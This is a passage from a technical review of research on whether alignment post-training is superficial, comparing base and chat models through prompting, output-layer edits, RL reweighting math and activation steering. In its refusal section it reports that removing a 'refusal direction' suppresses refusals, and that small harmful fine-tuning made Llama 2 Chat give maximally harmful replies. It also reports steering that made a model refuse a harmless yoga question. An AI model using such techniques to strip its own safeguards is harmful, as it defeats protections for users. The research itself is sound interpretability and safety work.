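In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) set the stricter goal of making a base model reproduce a particular chat model's replies. They put example replies from Llama 2 Chat into the Llama 2 base model's prompt, sampled five replies, and measured the overlap in word stems between the closest one and a real chat reply. On one set of open-ended questions the overlap was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between two replies from the chat model itself. On a set of controversial questions it was 0.31, compared with 0.36 between two chat replies.

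These scores came from the prompt that gave the base model the most help. It included a summary of the chat model's own reply to the same question, which supplied some of the content and organisation. The comparison also seems to set the best of five base replies against an average pair of chat replies. The scores are good evidence that the base model can write in this way, but weaker evidence that it would produce the same content without help.

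Lake and colleagues also found that a single chat model reply often covers points that the base model spreads over several replies. For example, when asked a controversial yes-or-no question, the base model usually took one side, while the chat model usually presented both. If post-training selects from what the base model can write, it sometimes selects content that the base model would rarely write as a single reply.

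None of these prompting results is evidence that the change happens in the late layers. A prompt doesn't change the weights, but attention can carry information from its examples into the reply's positions at every layer. The hidden state therefore already differs when it reaches the late layers, so URIAL is more like a change in earlier layers than a late override.

### Three rules applied to the output

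A purer test of the override reading would leave the base model's layers and prompt alone and edit only its output probabilities. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, did this with three rules that they wrote by hand. For a token w after the text x, the edited probability is

p_a(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules give each token a score, and p_rules is the softmax of the scores. Multiplying the two distributions therefore has the same effect as adding each token's score to its logit in the base model.

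| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| End the reply before long | The end-of-text token gains 15 · (tokens so far) / 250 |
| Favour or avoid 15 fixed tokens | "I" loses 5 and "should" loses 6, symbols used in the template's markers lose 4, and list symbols, line breaks and "!" gain 1 |
| Avoid repetition | Every token already used in the reply loses 1.5 |

After 100 tokens, for example, the end-of-text token has gained 6 logits, which multiplies its odds by about 400. According to Hewitt's blog post on the paper, the first rule keeps a base model from writing far too long, the second keeps it from copying the template's markers or falling back on phrases such as "I don't know", and the third keeps it from writing one reasonable sentence and then several variations on it.

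An automatic judge compared each model's replies with those of the same base model, Llama-2-7B, after instruction tuning on the LIMA data. It preferred the unmodified base model's reply 2.4% of the time and the rule-edited model's reply 24.4% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3%, and removing the third to 14.3%.

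The rules depend on the reply's length and the words in it, but not on the user's request. They are about as shallow as an override can be, yet they still produce recognisable answers. They lose three quarters of the comparisons to a small model tuned on about a thousand examples, so a fixed edit accounts for only part of what even light post-training does. This fits Zhou's layer exchange, in which about 31% of the chat model's late effect carried over to the base model's state. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning learns anything like these rules, and Hewitt writes that it probably doesn't.

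Since the rules ignore the request, the base model itself must connect the request with a suitable reply. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this connection by taking two requests with their replies and checking whether a model gives the matching reply a higher probability than the other one:

p(reply | request) > p(other reply | request)

The base version of Llama-2-7B ranked the matching reply above a random one in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning and 50% for guessing. For OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pretraining, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. So the base models rank matching replies as well as the tuned ones do, although they would normally write something else, such as another question. The test is not very demanding, however, because a reply about tiramisu shares words and subject matter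 with a request for a tiramisu recipe, and that alone would often be enough to rank it above a random reply.

Training experiments support the same conclusion. When Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's replies with the requests removed, the model still won 43.3% of comparisons against the normally tuned version. A model trained only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons, and it didn't answer every request with a poem. A model trained on chess games won 2.1%, no better than the base model, so not every kind of further training has this effect.

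Hewitt and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the 77.7% of tokens that Lin and colleagues found unshifted. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but identifying the other 5% and choosing better moves there could still take most of the strong engine's ability.

### Why reinforcement learning amounts to a reweighting

The theory of reinforcement learning gives the override reading what looks like stronger support. In the usual set-up, training rewards good replies and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of a complete reply y to some prompt, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

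J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The expression π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) does not add up to one over all replies. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

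J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the trained model, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π equals π*. The best possible trained model therefore gives each reply its original probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) give a similar proof in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

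Real training only approximates this optimum. The starting model π₀ has often already had supervised fine-tuning, so it is not always the base model. Some recent methods also drop the penalty.

Under this formula, reinforcement learning can turn a reply that the base model would practically never write into the usual one. A reply with zero probability would stay at zero, but softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, and the weights can be enormous. With β at 0.05, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e to the power 20, or nearly 500 million.

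### The same formula for a single token

A language model doesn't choose whole replies. It needs a probability for the next token, and the formula for that is less simple. Let s be the prompt and the reply so far, w a candidate for the next token, and c a possible continuation after w. The ideal trained model's probability of w is the total probability of all replies that begin with s and w, divided by the total for all replies that begin with s. Adding up π* over continuations gives

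π*(w | s) = π₀(w | s) · V(s, w) / Σ π₀(v | s) · V(s, v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and

V(s, w) = Σ π₀(c | s, w) · exp(r(s, w, c)/β)

V(s, w) is the average of exp(reward/β) over everything the starting model might write after w. Each token's logit receives a bonus of ln V(s, w), which depends on how well the reply is likely to turn out if it continues with that token.

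In this example, a model replies to a mathematics problem with two tokens. The first is "So" or "Wait", and the second is a right or wrong answer. The starting model begins with "So" 80% of the time and "Wait" 20% of the time. Its answer is right 10% of the time after "So" and 60% of the time after "Wait". A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. With β at 0.25, a right answer has a weight of e^4, or about 54.6, and a wrong one has a weight of 1.

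| Reply | Starting probability | Weight | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So", wrong answer | 0.72 | 1 | 0.06 |
| "So", right answer | 0.08 | 54.6 | 0.37 |
| "Wait", wrong answer | 0.08 | 1 | 0.01 |
| "Wait", right answer | 0.12 | 54.6 | 0.56 |

The probability of starting with "Wait" rises from 0.20 to 0.57. The per-token formula gives the same result. For "So", V is 0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9 × 1, or about 6.4. For "Wait", V is 0.6 × 54.6 + 0.4 × 1, or about 33.2. Multiplying each V by the word's starting probability gives 5.1 for "So" and 6.6 for "Wait", and 6.6 is 57% of the total.

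The logit of "Wait" rises by about 1.65 relative to that of "So". In the output alone, this looks like a modest change to a word with no mathematical content. The reward has no term for "Wait". The word gains because the model tends to solve this problem after writing it. On a problem where "So" more often leads to the right answer, "So" would gain instead, so a fixed preference for one word could not reproduce the effect.

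At the second token, after "So", the probability of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.86. The rule is simple, since it only multiplies the right answer's probability by 54.6 and renormalizes, but the network has to determine which answer is right to apply it.

### A small change that is expensive to calculate

Computing V exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 ten-token continuations. A trained network can't do this sum in a forward pass, so it has to learn an estimate.

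Jiao and colleagues describe another way to get the same distribution, without changing any weights. Their method draws N complete replies from the starting model, scores each, and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As N grows, the distribution of the chosen reply approaches π*. Each answer requires N complete replies and a way to score them, which shows how much work the estimate can replace. A network trained to produce π* directly has to fit whatever is useful in that search into its ordinary forward passes.

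The same contrast appears in linguistics. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) notes that in the 1990s, Optimality Theory replaced complex step-by-step procedures for generating language with simpler descriptions of what those procedures seemed designed to achieve. Good output can thus be simple to describe even when the procedure for producing it is complicated, and a language model has to carry out some such procedure as it writes.

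The formula therefore supports the override reading less than it first appears to. Any chat model can be described as a reweighted base model, since each token's bonus can be defined as the logarithm of the ratio of its chat probability to its base probability. The important question is how much processing the network needs to find the bonus. Hewitt's rules are a crude version of ln V that ignores the request and needs almost no processing. But for the mathematics problem, the bonus depends on the likely outcome of different approaches.

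Even then, the extra work does not have to happen in the late layers. The base model's middle layers might already hold a good estimate of whether an approach will succeed, and post-training would only have to connect it to the output. Alternatively, post-training might build the estimate, in either the middle or the late layers. The reweighting formula is the same in all three cases.

### The few words that steer the rest

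The high agreement between base and chat models also depends on the context Lin and colleagues gave the base model. At every position, the base model predicted the next word from the chat model's text up to that point, not from text it had generated itself.

The base model does not rank the chat model's token first for 22.3% of tokens, so the two models disagree about once every four or five tokens on average, and more often near the start. A base model generating on its own would therefore usually diverge from the chat model's response within the first few words. It might then repeat the question or invent new ones, which Lin and colleagues list among the typical failures of base models. The chat model's opening rules out those continuations, which makes later tokens much easier for the base model to predict. Many later tokens, such as the second half of a name, also follow almost automatically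 from the ones before them. A useful baseline would be the agreement between two unrelated models of similar quality reading the same text.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) measured how much the few disagreements matter. It compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with two versions trained with reinforcement learning for mathematics, one using SimpleRL and the other DAPO. On the trained models' own replies, the base and trained distributions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

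The team then had the base model generate text and replaced its token with one from the trained model wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into text generated by the trained model. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The percentages of replaced tokens count only cases where the token changed.

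| Main writer | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Replacing a few percent of the tokens could produce the whole gain from reinforcement learning or remove it. With SimpleRL, this took an average of 38 tokens per reply in one direction and 29 in the other. Most of the inserted base tokens were sensible choices that a reader might consider interchangeable with the originals, but the reasoning still went wrong. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were replaced, so the gain does not depend on a single word.

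These results support part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The base model can carry out most steps of a solution, and where the two models' distributions differed clearly, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. But the base model would rarely have found the solution by itself, so 90% agreement with the trained model doesn't mean it has 90% of that model's ability. The experiment made few edits to the text, but it had to run the trained model, a complete second network, at every position to find out where to intervene and which token to insert.

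Two models can also produce the same token through different computations, as Zhou's experiment with invented codes and Deng's fine-tuning with a penalty showed. The computation can therefore differ even at an unshifted position, while something as simple as a fixed bonus for "Hello" can cause a shift.

To tell whether an edit needs a little computation or a lot, researchers have to limit what the edit can calculate. They can freeze the base model's layers and retrain only the matrix that turns its final state into logits, which shows how much of the bonus that state already contains.

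## Retraining only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained a correction to the output matrix of the base Llama 2 model so that its predictions would imitate those of Llama 2 Chat. This is the most literal test of the late-override reading, because only the last step can change.

With h for the final state, W for the output matrix and ΔW for the trained correction, the edited model computes

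logits = (W + ΔW) h = W h + ΔW h

During training, both models receive the same text, and ΔW changes so as to minimise

Σ KL(p_chat ‖ p_edited)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Learning from another model's probabilities in this way is known as *distillation*. Chen and colleagues preferred it to fine-tuning on outside text, which could have taught the base model things that the chat model had never learned.

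The term ΔW h gives each token a bonus equal to a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state. Unlike the hand-written rules of Hewitt and colleagues, which ignored the user's request, this bonus can vary with the request, but it can use only what the base model's layers have already computed. If some number in the state is high for dangerous requests, ΔW can use it to make "sorry" more likely. But it can't favour "sorry" only when exactly one of two signals is present, because no weighted sum of the two expresses that condition.

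For Llama 2 7B, ΔW has about 131 million entries (4,096 × 32,000), so the edit is shallow only in layers.

### How much of the chat model comes back

Chen and colleagues trained ΔW on about 3,100 questions from four test sets and evaluated it on other questions from the same sets. The sets were GSM8K, ToxiGen, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and AdvBench (harmful requests). The AdvBench column below gives the share of replies that a GPT model rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

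| Model | GSM8K accuracy | TruthfulQA, true and informative | ToxiGen toxicity | AdvBench, most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 66% |
| 7B base, new output matrix | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 | 80% |
| 13B base, new output matrix | 22.6% | 55% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0.00 | 0% |

The edited models match the chat models on toxicity and safety. In mathematics, the edit closes 53% of the gap between the base and chat models at 7B and 62% at 13B. On TruthfulQA, it closes 94% of the gap at 7B and 67% at 13B.

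Chen and colleagues report averages of 58% for mathematics and 78% for truthfulness. We can reproduce both figures from the table by dividing the two models' total gain by their total gap, which for GSM8K is (10.3 + 16.0) / (19.3 + 25.8). Averaging the two models' percentages instead gives 58% and 80%. The TruthfulQA percentages differ widely between the models, and with only 100 test questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly ten points. The GSM8K scores are much more precise because they come from 1,319 questions.

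The edit also did better than the URIAL prompt and fine-tuning on the LIMA data, which reached 17.7% and 11.4% on GSM8K with the 13B model. The comparison is not quite fair, since neither URIAL nor LIMA used practice questions from the test sets.

The safety result has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues trained the edit on 421 AdvBench requests and tested it on only 100 others. They don't report testing whether it also causes the model to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The edited model evidently doesn't refuse everything, because it answers mathematics problems. A weighted sum of the base model's final state must therefore be enough to tell AdvBench requests from ordinary questions, whichever layers compute the difference.

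Chen and colleagues also tried a version that reads less of the base model. It takes the base model's logits, sets all but the k highest to zero, and predicts the correction from those:

logits_chat − logits_base ≈ M · top_k(logits_base)

M is a trained matrix. In tests, raising k above about 500, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, brought little benefit. The 7B version scored 11.1% on GSM8K and 46% on TruthfulQA, and none of its AdvBench replies received the worst rating.

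Because M works on logits, it can also be applied to a larger model with the same vocabulary. Trained on the 7B pair, M raised the 13B base model's score from 6.6% to 16.8% on GSM8K and from 23% to 55% on TruthfulQA, and again eliminated the most harmful replies. Since the correction carries over to a different stack of layers, it can't depend on the details of either stack. This part of the chat model's behaviour fits the override reading well.

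The same kind of correction can restore refusals. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a small dataset, 96% of the model's replies to AdvBench prompts were maximally harmful. Adding the correction reduced this share to 8% and lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point.

### The opening words and the wrong total

Chen and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the chat model at each position in 100 test samples to see where in a reply the edit works. The base and chat models differed most within about the first ten tokens, where the new output matrix reduced the divergence almost to zero. Later in the reply, the differences were smaller, but the matrix was less effective at removing them.

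One example shows both effects. Toula buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen, for a total of $694. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. The chat model begins "To find the total cost", works out $204, $160 and $330, and adds them correctly. The edited model begins the same way and gets the same three products, but gives their sum as $894.

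The edit changed the opening words, which then became part of the frozen layers' input. With "To find the total cost" in its input, the base model could do the multiplication itself. Some of the gain on GSM8K therefore comes from base-model computation triggered by a better opening.

The edit did not correct the addition, however. At the first digit of the total, the base model ranks "8" first and the chat model ranks "6" first. Chen and colleagues conclude that arithmetic requires combining information across tokens in a way that a new output matrix can't.

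The paper's other examples support the same conclusion. Asked for the total when an alarm rings 4, 12 and 6 times, the edited model breaks the problem into steps and reaches 22, as the chat model does. (The paper lists the correct answer as 12, evidently an error.) But asked how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the edited model writes a tidy explanation, leaves out one of the threes and answers 180 metres instead of 540.

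The edited models trail the chat models by nine or ten percentage points on GSM8K, which is better evidence than a few worked problems. The chat model's final state therefore contains something useful that this edit could not get from the base model's. We can't tell from the shortfall which layer added it, because both the late-computation and the upstream-change readings predict a shortfall. Training the matrix on more than 3,100 questions might also have reduced the gap.

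### Newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its chat version was weak at mathematics. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B v0.3 and a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

| Pair | GSM8K: base, edited, chat | Gap closed | TruthfulQA: base, edited, chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22.4%, 27.7%, 44.0% | 25% | 33%, 64%, 75% | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8%, 67.0%, 72.3% | 38% | 40%, 65%, 74% | 74% |

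The edit closes less of the mathematics gap in Qwen and Mistral than in either Llama 2 model. The Qwen figure is imprecise because the gap is only 8.5 points, but Mistral's gap is as wide as Llama 2's and the edit closes only a quarter of it. The edited Mistral model is also slightly less safe than the chat model, with 12% of its AdvBench replies maximally harmful against 6%. So the 58% average may partly reflect something specific to Llama 2.

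The most recent test used Olmo3-7B, an open model from late 2025. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained only the model's output layer, and its accuracy on GSM8K stayed well below what other methods achieved. Results were similar for translation and instruction-following. The test is close to the original experiment but differs in that they fine-tuned the layer on task data instead of distilling a chat model. *HeadEdit* (2026) also corrects behaviour through the output matrix, but it starts from instruction-tuned models, so it can't show how far changing that matrix would get a base model.

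### Superficial in the sense of short

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to the experiment's definition of "superficial". They see no reason to limit the term to what a linear output layer can read, and propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to make it perform a task.

Let T be a task, δ a level of performance, such as 70% accuracy on GSM8K, and θ the weights of a model. The *task complexity* given the model is

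C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

where P is a computer program and its length is in bits. C(T_δ) is the same quantity for a program that has no access to the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then says that there are many useful tasks for which C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones. The length of each program they found is an upper limit on the complexity. Some of the programs put examples in the model's prompt, some fine-tune the model on a few examples, and others load a small set of trained weights. The length includes the Python script and any data it stores, but not the model or standard software libraries. To store text in fewer bits, they compress it with the model itself. A token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of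 1 in 2, and ten bits if the probability is 1 in 1,024.

The programs were very short. On their own, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

Much of such a program is ordinary code. The scripts for the prompting methods alone take up 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program was one of these, the compressed prompt accounts for only 654 bits, which if anything makes the finding more striking. The other half of the hypothesis is harder to test, because nobody can estimate how long a program for GSM8K would have to be without a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and the claim that it would be very long is plausible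 but unproven.

By this measure, retraining the output layer is a poor way to adapt a model. Stored at 16 bits per number, the correction for Llama 2 7B would take about 2.1 billion bits, nearly half a million times the length of the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Chen and colleagues called this kind of edit superficial because it leaves the layers unchanged, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject it because it is long and inaccurate. The two groups measure different things. Restricting the edit to the output makes the experiment informative about which layers change the prediction.

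### The objection that performance keeps rising

If post-training only selected a format, a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance, and further examples should add little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found otherwise. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that require several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

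P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Such a law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the models in the study were still improving when the training data ran out.

They then used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes of Llama-3 models by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The total number of mistakes correlated more strongly with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, but the difference was small in mathematics (r² of 0.98 against 0.93), and each correlation was calculated from only a few training sizes.

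A more telling comparison held the number of training examples at 1,000. Llama-3-8B scored 46.5% on GSM8K after training on mathematics problems and 14.7% after training on the LIMA data. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' replies to the same problems, it rated the LIMA-trained model's reply better 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24%. Much of the early support for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from preference comparisons like this one, which favored the less accurate model.

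Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning helps a model use new facts. They put news from after the model's training into the prompt and asked questions that required one further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news item. The base model answered 34% correctly, and a version fine-tuned on older questions of the same type answered 71% correctly. Both had the relevant news in the prompt, so they differed in how well they used it, though familiarity with the question format probably helped the fine-tuned model too.

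In reply, Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that their definition includes the level of performance, so a task can have a short program for 70% accuracy but need a far longer one for 80%. In their own results, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical ImageNet image file. That program was some 275 times the length of the one for 72.2%, and even their largest programs did not improve substantially on 78.4%.

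Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the objection by weakening the hypothesis. They accept that the last part of the performance may require a great deal of information and claim only that a model can reach a high level with little. They also decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count, so the hypothesis is difficult to refute outright, and testing it becomes a matter of measuring how the score changes with program length.

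The curve does show that post-training lets the model perform near its best with a much shorter program. The best score found for the pretrained Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, 67.6%, required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference because the model was already near its best score. Post-training also raised the best score, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for the small model SmolLM3.

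Two details complicate this comparison. Both models' post-training included the GSM8K training questions. Also, the pretrained SmolLM3 came from the end of its first training stage, and its developers trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, so some of the rise from 58.4% to 82.8% may come from that extra training.

### Small changes that act at every layer

The shortest programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found use prompting, which affects every layer, as it does in URIAL. Their results therefore support the view that a little information is enough to elicit abilities the base model already has, but not that the change happens in the late layers.

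An extreme case comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Using reinforcement learning, they adjusted only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 26 bytes in all, and reported a rise in GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Their method changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

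where U, Σ and V come from the matrix itself, the P matrices are random and fixed, and only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on are trainable. Many matrices share the same few numbers, so 13 of them can alter the attention and MLP weights throughout the stack.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, a table with scores from an earlier study lists the starting model at 88.2% on GSM8K, which would make the gain less than four points. In that table, training the 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, and Llama models needed far more trainable numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps towards longer solutions.

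Moving an edit of fixed size between layers separates the two properties. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream after one chosen layer. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Where the trained vector enters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
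|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (untrained model) | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| After the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| After the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| After the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| After every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, no vector | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Adding a vector after the last layer changes only the output, and it closes about half of the gap to full fine-tuning in Qwen and a fifth in Llama. Adding a vector of the same size after the best layer closes about seven eighths of the gap in both models. The best layer is the 17th of 28 in Qwen and the 10th of 32 in Llama, which leaves 11 later layers in Qwen and 22 in Llama to process the change.

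Sinii and colleagues sampled the replies, so part of the gain comes from making the text less random. When the models always took their top-ranked token, the last-layer vector barely changed Llama's score (21.6, against 21.5 without training), while the best single-layer vector still raised it to 26.6.

In Qwen, the last-layer vector mainly makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit. Chen and colleagues' new output matrix made the same change in the bakery problem, where the reply began with "To find" instead of a heading.

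Moving the vector down by one layer added 7.5 points in Qwen. Sinii and colleagues traced this gain to the final layer's MLP, since a vector inserted after that layer's attention did just as well. This vector favoured the opening "To". It also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from ending its work too early.

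## Where refusal is computed and where it shows

Refusal looks like the clearest case of a late override. Given a dangerous request, a base model usually continues the text, while a chat model opens with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The two replies diverge within the first word or two. Chen and colleagues got a Llama 2 base model to refuse harmful requests by retraining only its output matrix.

A fixed bonus for "sorry", however, would make a model refuse every request. Some part of the network has to detect that a request is harmful, and some part has to turn that result into words. Post-training could have changed either part, or only the connection between them. The two parts may be at very different depths.

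### A direction that produces refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged its internal states separately for the two groups. The *refusal direction* at layer ℓ is the difference between the averages:

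r_ℓ = mean of h_ℓ over harmful requests − mean of h_ℓ over harmless requests

The states come from the template tokens between the request and the reply, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started writing. Averaging the states over many requests removes most of what is specific to any one request.

Adding this vector to the residual stream at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". With the vector added, the average log-odds of a refusal opening were 6.9 in Gemma 7B, or odds of nearly 1,000 to one, but only 0.1 in Llama-3 70B, or close to even. Removing the direction suppresses refusal, although the model can still write its usual refusal sentence when asked for those exact words.

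The position of the state along r has a great deal of control over whether the model refuses, but the network may take several steps to compute that position and several more to turn it into a refusal. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, and telling it apart from a real threat requires attention to combine several words. In Llama-3 8B, the most effective direction came from a state with 20 of the 32 layers still to come. Gemma's reply went on to explain that yoga poses can strain the body. A fixed bonus for "I cannot" would not have supplied that reason, so the later layers must have combined the added signal with the subject of the request.

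The refusal direction was found between 26% of the way through the layers in Llama-2 70B and 78% in Qwen 72B, with a median of 56%. In eight of the 13 models, it came before the 60% mark where Zhou's late stack begins. But Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search, because a vector added there could act directly on the words that open a refusal. Their results therefore show that a usable refusal signal exists well before the final layer, but not how much the last layers add to it.

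The refusal direction probably existed in some form before post-training. In the four models that Arditi and colleagues checked, the base version's states also aligned with the chat model's refusal direction much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The base models already distinguished the two kinds of request but did not act on the difference, much as Gemma's base model encoded the moral framing of a dilemma even though the framing did not affect its answers.

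### Harmfulness without refusal

Calling this a "refusal direction" assumes that it represents preparing to decline rather than recognising harm. A contrast between harmful and harmless requests can't separate the two, because chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in these datasets. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises later experiments that did separate them. In 2025, Zhao and others found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some prompts suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

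The two directions can be nearly unrelated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Harmful and harmless requests were still very easy to tell apart along the harmfulness direction, with a d′ of 5.01.

*HARC* (2026), a paper on training methods that tie the two directions together, reports that they differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the idea that late layers convert a judgment about the request into a decision about the reply. But the difference could also arise because the state near the output has to encode the next word, so any refusal direction measured there will come to resemble the direction for "I", whatever the earlier layers have done.

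Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests for help with a crime, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any one of them had almost the same effect. The unmodified model refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless requests in a test set, and adding any one direction raised both rates to at least 92%.

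These rates are nearly identical partly because Joad and colleagues chose the strength of the addition so that refusals reached at least 90%. But they report much the same pattern at lower strengths, with the non-safety directions taking effect somewhat more gradually. The directions differed most clearly in the wording of the replies. The direction taken from questions about the model's personal life led to replies about not being human, and the one from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

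To explain this, Joad and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The 11 directions shared a core of features and also drew on others specific to one or a few kinds of refusal. The researchers therefore describe a shared control for whether the model refuses, with other features shaping how it refuses. Wollschläger and others, whose work *Minionese* also summarises, go further and find families of directions that can each control refusal.

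All this makes a single late switch unlikely. The state in the middle layers already encodes what kind of refusal is needed, and the later layers turn that into a suitable reply.

### What attention and MLPs contribute

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* assigns the two steps to different parts of a layer. The study separately examines what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream in each layer, across 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

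The harmfulness test measured how well a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless requests using only attention's output or only the MLPs' output. In all 36 models, attention's output was more informative on average, especially in early layers. Early attention also made the two groups easier to separate in the residual stream, while the MLPs hardly changed this. Post-training did not systematically improve the separation, because the requests were already about as separable in the base models as in the chat models.

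For refusal, the study decodes the state with the final unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, and compares words that open refusals with words that open helpful replies:

R(h) = ln Σ exp(refusal logits) − ln Σ exp(compliance logits)

An MLP's contribution is the change in R when its output is added to the residual stream. Subtracting the average contribution on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones removes any general tendency to favor refusal words. If an MLP raises R by an average of 2 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones, its adjusted contribution is 1.5.

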